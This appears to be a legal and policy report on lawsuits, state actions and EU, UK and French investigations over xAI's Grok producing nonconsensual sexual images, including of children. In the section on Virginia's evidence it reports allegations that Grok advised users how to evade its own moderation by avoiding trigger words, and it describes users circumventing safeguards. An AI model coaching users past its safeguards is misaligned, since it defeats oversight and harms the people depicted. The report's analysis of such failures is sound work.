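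A man abused her when she was of preschool age, and pictures of the abuse have circulated for about 20 years. Police and child protection groups keep digital fingerprints of them. Irish Examiner's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos* reports that, according to her lawyers, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection used these fingerprints to find AI-generated images of her on X. Margaret Mabie, one of the lawyers, said it is often impossible to prove that a child in generated material is real, but that here the link to a known series identifies the victim. That would put the images outside the protection of *Ashcroft*.

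The fingerprints are weaker evidence about training. A match suggests that a new picture closely resembles an old one, which could happen if a user uploaded an abuse image and asked Grok to alter it. That would be a terrible failure by xAI, but it wouldn't require the image to have been in Grok's training data. According to CyberScoop, the plaintiffs also argue in their complaint that any abuse images on X were likely included, because Grok's terms treat posts on X as training material. This is a reasonable suspicion, but it depends on what xAI filtered out before training, and the plaintiffs would probably need xAI's records to prove it.

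### xAI sues its users

On July 14 xAI sued a South Carolina man in federal court in Texas, accusing him of using Grok to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. Police had arrested him earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the case as apparently the first that an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. The case also went to Judge O'Connor.

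xAI's terms say that users will indemnify the company, meaning that they'll cover its losses and legal costs if their use of Grok leads to a claim. xAI wants the court to enforce that promise, award damages and bar the man from opening new accounts. Techdirt found no sign that his alleged victims had sued xAI, so it wasn't clear what costs he would be covering. In late August xAI sued two more users who were facing criminal charges, this time to recover the costs of suits that their victims had filed, according to the Irish Examiner.

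Under the same theory, xAI could in principle sue users who broke no federal criminal law. Techdirt quotes a rule in xAI's terms against "undressing or nudifying real persons", which could cover editing a photo of an adult to show them in a bikini. The threat of a lawsuit might deter some users, but few individuals could pay a large judgment or the cost of defending a class action. If a defendant doesn't respond, the court could rule for xAI by default, without hearing a lawyer argue that it is unfair to bind an ordinary user to such a clause.

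## State attorneys general and consumer protection law

Every state has a consumer protection law that prohibits businesses from deceiving their customers, so state attorneys general can sue X and xAI over what they told the public. If X promised protection from nonconsensual sexual images and failed to provide it, a state can seek penalties for deception without proving that any particular picture was a crime. A woman who sues xAI herself has to show what Grok did to her photo, and the federal intimate-image laws don't help her if the result showed her in an ordinary bikini.

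The state also doesn't have to identify the people in the pictures or establish their ages, which it could not realistically do for millions of images. Section 230 is less of an obstacle too, because a company's promises are its own speech. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the Ninth Circuit let users of an anonymous messaging app sue over its broken promise to unmask bullies, though it rejected their claims about the app's design. The First Amendment, which xAI has invoked against Minnesota's ban on nudification technology, doesn't protect misleading advertising.

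But consumer law mainly protects people as customers. A woman who has never used X can't have relied on its promises, even if a stranger posted her photo there. She would benefit from a court order that made Grok safer, but civil penalties normally go to the government.

Jay Jones, Virginia's attorney general, gave Reuters a more practical reason for the states' involvement: "In the absence of federal action, AGs have stepped into the breach" (Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok*, 2026).

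### California and Arizona investigate

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on January 14, 2026, the day X announced its ban on revealing edits of real people. Two days later he sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing nonconsensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material. Such a letter carries no penalty of its own, but it makes it harder for a company to claim later that it didn't know about a problem. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, opened a separate investigation in mid-January.

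According to KQED, California is investigating whether the pictures violate the state's laws, a broader question than whether xAI misled consumers. Neither state is known to have announced findings, a settlement or a penalty. Neither had sued by November 23, since Claims Journal calls Virginia and Oregon the first states to do so.

These investigations could still reveal how many sexualized pictures people made on the website and app. Attorneys general can usually demand a company's internal records before deciding whether to sue, and xAI's records are the best hope of finding out.

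### The letter from 35 attorneys general

On January 23, a bipartisan group of attorneys general from 31 states, three territories and the District of Columbia sent xAI a joint letter. The signatories listed by the Washington State Attorney General's Office include the attorneys general of Arizona, Oregon and Virginia, but not California.

The attorneys general accused xAI of using Grok's permissiveness as a selling point and wrote that the ability to make nonconsensual intimate images "appears to be a feature, not a bug", according to the Maryland Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*. They also acknowledged that xAI's recent measures seemed to have reduced the number of such images. They wanted assurances that the safeguards were "effective, durable, and consistently enforced", according to the D.C. Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Schwalb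 Demands That X Stop Flood*.

The North Carolina Department of Justice summarizes four demands. xAI was to explain how it would:

- make Grok incapable of producing nonconsensual sexual images
- eliminate those it had already produced
- take action against the users who had made them
- let X users control whether Grok could edit their content

xAI fell well short on the first. In the week after the letter, Grok still complied with most of Reuters' test requests. On the second, Wired was still finding sexual deepfakes of famous women on grok.com in June. X partly met the fourth demand in March with its switch for blocking edits, but the switch stopped only people who tagged @Grok under a photo.

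The company did the most to meet the third demand. It suspended tens of thousands of accounts, reported users to the CyberTipline and began suing some of them in July. These actions fit its view that the users were to blame, and this demand also required the fewest changes to Grok.

The letter had no legal force, and the states that signed it could not fine xAI for a poor answer. Its main effect may be as evidence, because both states that sued in November had signed it and can show that they told xAI about the problem ten months earlier.

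### Baltimore goes first

Baltimore sued on March 24, eight months before any state did. The city has its own Consumer Protection Ordinance, and *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026) accuses X Corp., two xAI companies and SpaceX of unfair and deceptive trade practices.

Baltimore points to the companies' published rules. X told users that it prohibited nonconsensual sexual content and the sexual exploitation of children, and that it allowed adult nudity only if it was produced consensually. xAI's policies forbade sexualized depictions of real people and of minors. The city alleges that these assurances harmed residents who came across abusive pictures in their feeds while using X as an ordinary social network, and residents who posted photos of themselves or their children without being told that Grok might sexualize those photos.

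Users break rules on every large site, and that alone doesn't normally make a rule against abusive posts a false promise. Baltimore responds that the companies, "themselves, are violating" the rules "through Grok". This argument is strong for the @Grok replies, because xAI's model made those pictures and the chatbot's own account published them. It is weaker for a picture that someone made in the app and then uploaded to X, because the user posted it.

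Some of Baltimore's other allegations go further than its claim about broken promises requires. The city says Grok produced sexualized images "autonomously", with only limited prompts, although many of the known requests plainly asked it to remove a woman's clothes. It also says that output of these images "exploded" when xAI released Grok 4.1 around November 17, 2025, but public counts show the surge about six weeks later. These problems don't defeat the claim, but the defendants could easily attack both allegations.

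The city also relies on Musk's own posts, noting that he replied "Perfect" to Grok's picture of him in a bikini and shared an image of a SpaceX rocket topped with a woman's undressed body. These posts may show that he was promoting the trend, though he had consented to the picture of himself.

Baltimore is asking for a jury trial, civil penalties for each violation, an injunction, restitution for consumers, and disgorgement, which would make the companies give up money they earned through illegal conduct. The latest confirmed step in the case is the filing of the complaint.

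### What Virginia and Oregon allege

On November 23, Jones and Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, both Democrats, sued the same four companies in their own state courts. In October, Virginia had warned the companies of possible legal action, according to Free Press Journal's *Virginia & Oregon Sue Elon Musk's Companies*. Virginia's consumer law generally requires the state to give a business such a notice, and a chance to explain itself or settle, before suing.

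Virginia accuses the companies of misrepresenting which safeguards they had and how well they enforced them, and of intentionally concealing the risks, according to Popular AI, a newsletter that compared the two complaints. *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, the Virginia Attorney General's Office's announcement of the suit, quotes Jones as saying that X had misled millions of Virginians with accounts into believing "their data and images would be safe on the platform".

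Oregon likewise alleges that the companies gave misleading assurances, and it accuses them of failing to disclose serious defects they knew about when people received the product. Unlike Virginia, it also claims that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an "unconscionable" practice. Duncan (2026), in *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, announced the suit as part of Rayfield's Keeping Kids Safe Initiative.

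The states call two kinds of statements false. The first is general policy, such as X's "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and xAI's ban on sexually exploiting children, both of which Oregon cites, Silverman reports. A court might treat "zero tolerance" as a description of the company's attitude that is too vague to be true or false. The second is X's January 14 announcement that it had introduced technical measures to stop @Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing. This is easier to test because it is a specific claim about how a product works. X worded it to cover only the @Grok account, but that may not protect the company, because courts in consumer cases often consider the overall impression a statement creates.

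### The evidence for the two suits

Virginia relies partly on xAI's published system prompt, which told Grok to "assume good intent". According to OPB, the state also argues that most major AI developers designed their products to prevent people from making sexualized images. Reuters' tests of three rival chatbots support this comparison.

The most interesting new evidence comes from Virginia's investigators, who allegedly found that Grok's image moderation was inconsistent and that the chatbot advised users how to get past it by avoiding the words that triggered it. Popular AI places the inconsistent results shortly before the suit, so they may be the most recent test of Grok's safeguards by anyone outside the company. The advice may not have worked, but giving it is hard to reconcile with a promise of strict enforcement. The published accounts of the complaint don't give the investigators'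 success rate, which would help a court judge how serious the problem still was.

Oregon focuses on missing safeguards, alleging that Grok lacked adequate filters for requests and finished images, independent evaluations, and effective monitoring of the tricks that users developed. It also alleges too little red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) before release. xAI's records should settle much of this, since they should include any such tests and filters it ran.

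The state also cites CyberTipline reports from xAI and X Corp., which rose 88 percent, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. These figures are consistent with Oregon's allegation but don't prove it. The surge in images is an obvious explanation for the increase, but the totals also include X's ordinary reports about material that users uploaded, and a company sends more reports when it searches harder. xAI was also resubmitting earlier reports at about this time, which could account for some of the increase if the National Center counted them again.

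Some of the states' evidence could also help the defendants. xAI advertised "spicy" answers from the beginning, marketed a mode for sexual content and published the permissive instructions that Virginia now quotes. Its lawyers can argue that it deceived no one, because it openly sold the product as less restricted than the competition.

The states can reasonably reply that a customer could know Grok was permissive and still believe xAI when it said that it protected children and banned pornographic pictures of real people. Few people who post family photos on X read system prompts on GitHub. xAI was open about allowing adult fiction, but it never advertised Grok as a tool for undressing real people, and its published policies prohibited that.

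### The company's defense

X's safety team responded the same day, saying that bad actors had got around the safeguards and that the company had promptly tightened them. The statement did not directly address the lawsuits, according to Claims Journal.

The company can defend itself against a consumer claim partly by arguing that users circumvented its safeguards, because saying that it has safeguards doesn't promise that nobody will ever defeat them. If most of the abusive pictures came from disguised requests, the states would have trouble showing that the company's assurances were false. But many of the successful requests in January used no disguise. If Virginia is right that Grok suggested ways around its own moderation, the company also can't blame circumvention entirely on users.

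Its claim to have acted promptly is less useful. Later improvements don't make an earlier statement true, though they can persuade a judge to impose a smaller penalty or narrower injunction.

The company said in November that its classifiers screen every request and every image, which may have created a new risk for it. Unlike "zero tolerance", this is a factual claim about how the product works, and the states could use it against the company if the records show otherwise.

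### Why the counting of violations matters

Virginia can ask for up to $2,500 for each willful violation. Oregon's limit is $25,000, according to Popular AI. A violation is willful in Oregon if the business knew or should have known that its conduct was illegal, so the state doesn't have to prove that anyone at xAI set out to deceive people. Virginia's penalty provision has no such definition, but continuing a practice after formal notice from the attorney general is initial evidence of willfulness. That could make the companies' conduct after the October warning important.

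Suppose a court found 10,000 willful violations. The maximum would be $25 million in Virginia (10,000 × $2,500) and $250 million in Oregon (10,000 × $25,000). But a court first has to decide what one violation is, and that choice can matter far more than the difference between the states. The numbers of violations in this table are invented to show the range:

| What the court counts | Violations | Virginia maximum | Oregon maximum |
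|---|---|---|---|
| Each false statement | 10 | $25,000 | $250,000 |
| Each abusive picture | 10,000 | $25 million | $250 million |
| Each account holder misled | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion | $25 billion |

Oregon wants the court to count every misrepresentation, omission and unconscionable tactic separately, but the two sides could still disagree about what counts as one violation. If X posted one misleading statement and 100,000 Oregonians read it, the state could count 100,000 violations and the company only one. Oregon may be able to count more violations under its claim about undisclosed defects, because that claim concerns what people didn't know when they received the product, and each new user received Grok separately.

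Courts are unlikely to impose the largest totals, because the figures are maximums, judges can impose much less, and the Constitution prohibits excessive fines. Oregon values its claim at more than $1 million in its complaint and leaves the amount of the penalties to be decided at trial. Virginia also intends to prove the number of violations at trial.

Even $250 million would equal about two weeks of SpaceX's AI division's 2025 operating loss, and $25 million would equal about a day and a half. The companies might therefore care more about an injunction. Both states are seeking one, along with any profits from the alleged violations, and Virginia is also seeking restitution for consumers. Restitution could be small, because most people who used @Grok's image tools before January 9 had paid nothing.

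As of early December, no court had ruled on either state's allegations. If the states win, the wording of the injunctions will determine how much changes for the people in the photos. If a court only prohibited false claims about safeguards, the companies could comply either by improving Grok or by no longer promising that it was safe. Oregon's unconscionability claim is valuable because it challenges the decision to offer the tool without adequate safeguards, which the companies couldn't remedy just by describing Grok more honestly. However, that claim may be harder to win because it is closer to the design claims that the Ninth Circuit rejected in the Yolo case.

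## EU and UK platform investigations and the new bans on nudification tools

When X added the edit image button in December 2025, both EU and UK law already required it to consider how people might abuse a major new feature before launching it. The European investigations of X are therefore mostly about how the company prepared. A regulator has to show that X failed to look for an obvious danger, or found it and did too little, but doesn't have to identify the woman in a photo or show that X deceived its customers.

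### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to "very large" platforms, including X, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Articles 34 and 35 require X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). These risks come from how a service is built or used on a large scale, for example from a feature that lets anyone edit a stranger's photo and publish the result.

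At least once a year, the company has to identify these risks, judge how likely and serious they are, and choose measures to reduce them. An independent auditor checks the work. The company must also assess the risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them.

The risks include illegal content, harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and effects on gender-based violence. X must therefore consider the harm from bikini edits even in countries where they are legal. Few of the other laws that authorities have applied to Grok cover these pictures as easily.

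### The Commission's investigation of Grok on X

The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act, opened a formal investigation of X on January 26, 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the site, including the spread of manipulated sexual images and possible CSAM. The Commission wrote that these risks "seem to have materialised". It is also investigating whether X submitted the required risk report before launching Grok's functions.

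The question about the report may be the easiest to answer, because the Commission knows what it received. X could argue that no single launch was important enough to require a report, since Grok's image tools arrived in stages during 2025, each a modest change to an existing chatbot. This argument is weakest for the edit image button. People had been publicly using Grok to undress women for more than seven months before the button appeared, so X had good reason to expect that a more visible editing tool would make the problem worse.

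The Commission can demand documents, interview people, inspect offices and, in urgent cases, order temporary measures. It can also accept binding commitments from X and close the case without a fine. If it finds a violation, it can fine the provider up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. SpaceX now owns X, so the limit would be much higher if the Commission counted the whole group's turnover.

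The Commission had still not decided the case in early December. Before it can fine a company, it has to send preliminary findings and let the company read the file and respond. It sent Meta preliminary findings in a case over scam advertisements on December 3, more than two and a half years after opening that case, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Grok case had been open for ten months, which is not unusually long for a DSA case but is a long wait for a decision about a feature that people abused on this scale within days.

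### X's other DSA cases

On the day it opened the Grok case, the Commission also extended an investigation begun in December 2023 into X's recommender systems, the software that selects which posts people see.

In a separate case, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules on December 5, 2025, weeks before the surge in images. It was the first fine under the DSA, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026). In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the rules, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports. The plan was part of that earlier case, so its approval does not mean the Commission was satisfied with X's safeguards for Grok.

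### What X's risk reports left out

X has produced three annual risk reports under the DSA, and none of them mentions Grok as a possible risk. The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) examined the reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* and concluded that X could not lawfully leave Grok out. She argues that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's own service or a related system that X should have assessed.

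Vergnolle's argument about related systems matters for the edit image button, which appears on X but takes the user to grok.com. If X could exclude everything that happens after the click, it could avoid assessing a feature by running it on another website. She wants the Commission to rule that platforms cannot do this.

X had been deploying Grok on the site since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). A report written before December 2025 could therefore have assessed the general risk of putting an image generator on a social network, but not the button, which did not exist yet.

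One of the three reports also classes the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". It acknowledges that this is a "highly adversarial area", where offenders keep trying to defeat the controls, but concludes that X is managing the risk. X may have meant that the risk was low after accounting for its safeguards, which is a normal way to report risk. But that rating would be justified only if the safeguards worked, and X's usual check for known illegal images could not detect a picture Grok had just made.

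Vergnolle also found that X wrote about protecting minors mostly in terms of age checks and children's access to the site. This leaves out a child whose photo somebody else posts. She may not have an account, so an age check on X would not protect her.

Vergnolle overstates the evidence on one point. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that there were 23,000 images of likely children, and she describes all of them as CSAM. Her criticism of the risk reports doesn't depend on that number, because X had a duty to examine the danger before anyone could count the images.

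### Ofcom's investigation

The UK's communications regulator acted three weeks before the Commission. Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to explain how it was protecting people in the UK. X met the deadline. On January 12 Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, to examine whether X had:

- assessed the risk that people in the UK would see illegal content, and updated the assessment before making significant changes
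- taken appropriate steps to keep users from seeing nonconsensual intimate images and CSAM
- removed illegal content quickly once it knew about it
- considered people's privacy
- assessed the risks to children and used effective age checks for pornography

The first duty resembles the DSA's. Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risk before it introduced or changed Grok, according to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Act. But under UK law, a platform has to send Ofcom its assessment only if Ofcom formally asks for it, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement action against X Twitter under the Online Safety Act*. The DSA requires X to send the Commission its report before the launch, which at least gives the regulator a chance to object first.

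The UK duties are also narrower for adults, because they cover only content that is illegal in the UK. Ofcom therefore has to consider whether a picture edited to show a woman in a bikini counts as an illegal intimate image. The Commission can largely avoid that question by treating the pictures as a risk to women's well-being.

Ofcom can order X to fix its failings and fine it up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing violations, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it. Ofcom called blocking a significant step that could affect freedom of expression, and said it was unlikely to seek it routinely.

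### The gap for chatbots

Ofcom considered investigating xAI as well, but found that the Online Safety Act gave it little power over Grok's own website and app. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for social networks, search engines and pornography sites. In its February 3 update, Ofcom explained that the Act doesn't apply to a chatbot if people interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography.

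Even a chatbot that does one of these things is only partly covered. The rules on illegal content generally apply to a picture if users can share it with each other on the service or if the chatbot found it through a search. They don't apply to a sexual picture that Grok makes for one person in a private conversation. If that picture is pornographic, the provider has to keep children from seeing it, but this duty doesn't protect the woman in the picture.

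Ofcom said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. It could investigate X over a bikini picture in an @Grok reply, but not xAI over a far more explicit picture made privately in the app. It was still considering a case about xAI's age checks. The government said it would look at how to regulate chatbots. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, could examine how xAI developed Grok, and opened its own investigation the same day.

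### Where the UK case stood in the autumn

On October 14 Ofcom announced that the investigation had entered a new phase, in which it would decide whether X had met its duties. Ofcom had found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom dropped this part of the case because X had since changed its systems to block the material consistently. The remaining investigation covered only illegal content and X's handling of reports and complaints.

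The change removes age checks from the investigation, but the remaining part concerns the women and children in Grok's pictures. Several women said X had rejected their reports of degrading images, and Ofcom can now compare such complaints with X's records. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), still listed the investigation as open.

The same announcement covered a separate matter, X's first quarterly report on suspected hate and terrorist content. X had met agreed targets for reviewing reports faster, though Ofcom still had concerns. Six days later, Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told members of Parliament that the regulator wanted to change companies' behavior as well as fine them, and gave X as an example of a company that "has changed", according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026). He did not mention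 Grok in that remark and may have meant the faster reviews. Ofcom still has to issue a provisional decision and hear X's response before it can find a violation.

Ofcom was also tightening the rules for every platform. In September it warned companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

### The EU's ban on nudification tools

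In July 2026 the EU added a ban on nudification tools to the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, and the ban took effect on December 2. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

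These prohibitions would be impossibly broad if they applied to every model capable of making such a picture, since almost any image generator could do so without safeguards. The EU therefore prohibits a company from offering a system only in two situations:

- The system's purpose is to make the prohibited material.
- The material is a foreseeable result that people can reproduce without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

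A typical nudify app falls into the first group. Grok could fall only into the second, because xAI offers it as a general assistant. A regulator would have to show that people could repeatedly get such pictures from Grok and that xAI's safeguards were inadequate.

The EU gives examples of safeguards, including removing harmful training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and checking finished images. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance that people can make it. A company must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report, including cases where users get around the safeguards. xAI could not defend itself just by showing that users had disguised their requests, because the EU expects companies to anticipate foreseeable tricks.

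xAI could have difficulty with the comparison with the state of the art, because Grok did far worse than three rival chatbots in Reuters' January tests. But the reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex, so a regulator would need new tests to apply the ban. Those tests would have to examine Grok as it has operated since December 2, because the ban does not apply to what Grok made the previous winter.

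The ban does much less about individual users because it applies to "deployers", a term the AI Act defines to exclude people who use a system for personal, non-professional reasons. A teenager who digitally undresses a classmate in a photo for fun would therefore usually fall under national criminal law instead. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalize publishing sexually explicit deepfakes without consent.

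### Who enforces the ban

The Commission enforces the ban for AI systems built into very large platforms, which covers @Grok on X. Its AI Office also supervises systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. This should give it power over Grok's website and app, provided xAI's model qualifies as general-purpose. The EU would then have one authority for all the ways people use Grok. In the UK, Ofcom can examine X but not most of what happens in the Grok app.

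For AI built into a large platform, the Commission is supposed to start with the risk assessments that the DSA already requires. X did not mention Grok in its reports, which could slow enforcement of the new ban as well.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts applies, as Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A small nudify business with €1 million in annual turnover would face a fine of at most €70,000. If it were very profitable, it might treat that as a cost of doing business, so orders to shut it down could matter more than fines.

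The ban had little visible effect on such businesses at first. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon of December 2, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament described in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites drew over 38 million visits worldwide in October, more than 6 million of them from the EU. The one site that seemed to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law.

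Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the Parliament who had been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". The first day is too early to conclude that nobody will enforce the ban, but the sites' operators had known the start date for months. The Commission had formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were preventing the spread of nudification tools. Starting with those companies is sensible because they are much easier to reach than an anonymous site operator abroad.

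National authorities may have been poorly prepared to enforce the ban. Months before it took effect, one national regulator said that practical enforcement arrangements were "not yet fully defined", according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*. The regulator still did not know how the EU would divide the work between national authorities and the AI Office.

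### How the EU, UK and Canada treat a bikini edit

The EU's ban probably does not cover the kind of picture that made Grok notorious. For adults, it covers only depictions of intimate parts, such as genitals or exposed breasts, and of explicit sexual activity. It expressly excludes realistic pictures of partly nude people when no intimate parts are visible. A picture of a woman in an ordinary opaque bikini is therefore outside the ban, even if a stranger made it to humiliate her. The ban would probably cover a picture of her in transparent clothing that reveals her breasts.

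The prohibition on CSAM has a similar limit. It uses an older EU definition that requires the material to show sexually explicit conduct or a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. A sexualized edit of a girl in a swimsuit could fall outside that definition too.

UK law had already banned sharing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since February 6, 2026, it has also been illegal to create such an image or ask for one to be created, according to Ofcom. Unlike the US Take It Down Act, the new offense covers someone who privately asks Grok for an image and never shows it to anyone. Most people who joined the trend did so about a month before the offense took effect, but the ban on sharing already applied to them.

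The UK definition is broader than the EU's. A body part counts as exposed if it is visible through transparent clothing or covered only by underwear. A bikini covers about the same area as underwear, so a prosecutor could reasonably argue that a bikini edit qualifies. The defense can reply that swimwear isn't underwear and that people wear it in public.

The UK government has also planned a ban on nudification tools. In January ministers said it would cover the supply of tools designed to make nonconsensual intimate images. That wording fits nudify apps but may miss a general chatbot, because xAI can say it designed Grok for many other purposes. The EU avoided this weakness by also covering systems with inadequate safeguards.

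Canada's amendment on "nearly nude" images addresses the bikini problem more directly. In everyday language, a woman in a small bikini is nearly nude, so a prosecutor would not need to argue that swimwear resembles underwear. But the phrase is vaguer than a list of body parts, so courts would have to decide whether it includes a modest swimsuit or a sports bra.

| Rule | Main target | Adult in an opaque bikini | Adult in revealing transparent clothing |
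|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Companies offering AI tools | Not covered | Probably covered |
| UK creation offense | The person who makes or requests the image | Arguable | Covered |
| UK tool ban, as planned | Suppliers of tools designed for the purpose | Depends on the final wording | Probably covered |
| Canadian amendment | "Nearly nude" images | Probably covered | Probably covered |

There is a reasonable case for the EU's narrower rule. Fashion retailers use AI to let customers try on clothes, and a recital, an explanatory passage in the regulation, mentions these tools as remaining lawful. A ban on putting people in swimwear would affect these tools and would require software to infer a user's motives from an ordinary request. But the EU could have required consent for revealing edits of a real person, as it did for nudes. Without that requirement, women edited into swimwear must rely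 mainly on the DSA and national law.

### Was the problem missing law or weak enforcement?

Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the ban, told Euronews (2026) that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty". Before the ban, the EU treated deepfakes mainly as a problem of content, privacy and transparency, and no single law specifically prohibited nudification tools. A victim could complain about a picture, but the company behind the tool could say it had only built software.

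Vergnolle doubts that more rules are the answer and argues that the EU should first enforce the ones it has. X was already required to assess Grok but failed to mention it in three reports. The Commission receives those reports, so it could have noticed the omission before the surge. She asks how the Commission will handle harder subjects such as disinformation if it can't enforce the DSA when the harm includes CSAM.

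The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applied to X and required it to assess the risks of @Grok before launch, including harms that are not illegal. Enforcing the DSA in the summer of 2025, after the first reports of Grok undressing women, might have prevented much of the damage on X. The new ban on nudification tools would have helped less, because it excludes most bikini edits.

McNamara has the better argument on everything outside the largest platforms. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites linked to this kind of abuse for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, of whom 46 were women, about one in six of the Parliament's female members. Manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, were online at the time. Many of the 50 were counted as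 "associated with" such material because they appeared in leftover search results or on pages that advertised nudify tools beside their portraits.

Most of this material is on small sites, often outside the EU, where the DSA's strongest duties don't apply. Before December, the EU had no ban it could use directly against the companies that made the tools. Shultz and colleagues also note that the US and UK now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, while the EU still has no fixed deadline. They want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to share responsibility, which would help with sites that ignore European regulators.

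In the UK, the law itself was a larger part of the problem. Ofcom opened its case within a week of contacting X, but Parliament had not given it powers over private image generation. Katten asks whether an act designed for content that people post is suitable for AI-generated abuse, or whether the UK needs a separate law.

### The charge of censorship

Musk has accused the UK government of censorship, and senior US politicians have made the same complaint about the DSA. In December 2025, before the Commission announced the €120 million fine, Vice President JD Vance wrote that the EU was going to punish X for refusing to censor. The US government later said it would join Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The fine concerns transparency rules, so overturning it would not show that the Grok investigation was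 censorship. But Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the US administration to scale back DSA enforcement as a whole, which could affect the Grok case too.

The critics have reason to worry about vague duties. A platform that could lose 6 percent of its turnover for failing to reduce harm to people's "well-being" may decide that removing lawful posts is safer than defending them. The public may never learn how much satire or political argument is lost this way, because the company removes it without an order from the regulator.

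Ofcom says it is "not a censor" and does not tell platforms which posts or accounts to remove. It judges whether their systems are adequate, and X can keep content that is illegal in the UK available in other countries. This answers the claim that the UK wants to control what Americans see, but it is less reassuring to British users if X's software filters too broadly and removes their lawful posts.

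The concern is much weaker for the EU's new ban. The EU acknowledges that the ban restricts freedom of expression but argues that the restriction is justified because it covers only realistic sexual depictions of identifiable people who have not consented. The ban still allows cartoons, as well as a bikini picture that mocks a politician. Prohibiting a realistic nude of that politician does very little to limit a user's ability to criticize her.

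## The criminal investigations in France and Ireland

French prosecutors were already investigating X when the surge of sexualized images began. They had opened the case in January 2025 over the site's algorithm, and by May 2026 they wanted judges to place Musk under formal investigation. Irish police have instead investigated individual images and the people who made them. The European Commission can fine X under the Digital Services Act. A criminal court can also send an executive to prison, but it needs proof of a crime.

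### From algorithms to Grok

In July 2025, the Paris prosecutor's office (2025) announced that it had received two reports on January 12 alleging that someone was using X's algorithm for foreign interference. One came from Eric Bothorel, a member of parliament, and the other from the cybersecurity director of a public agency, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercrime Unit of Paris Prosecutors Raid Elon Musk’s X Offices in France* (2026). The prosecutors suspected organized tampering with a data-processing system and organized fraudulent extraction of data. Both are offenses under France's computer crime law, which is more often associated with hacking than with how a company runs its own algorithm. Musk denied the accusations that month and called the investigation "politically motivated".

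The case was then a preliminary investigation, which a prosecutor directs and which doesn't require charges against anyone. In November 2025 the prosecutors expanded it to cover complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of minors, and denial of crimes against humanity. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) connects the part about images of minors to Grok, but prosecutors added that part about a month before X launched the edit image button.

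The prosecutors were reacting to a fall in X's reports of abuse material. Reuters' *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk’s X* (2026) explains that in 2025 X replaced a child-protection tool called SAFER with its own system. X's reports about France to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children fell by 81.4 percent between June and October. Such a steep drop in four months probably means that the new system found less or that X reported less of what it found, though less abuse on X could in principle explain it. Weaker detection or reporting would not be enough to convict an executive of complicity, because under French law an accomplice must have helped knowingly.

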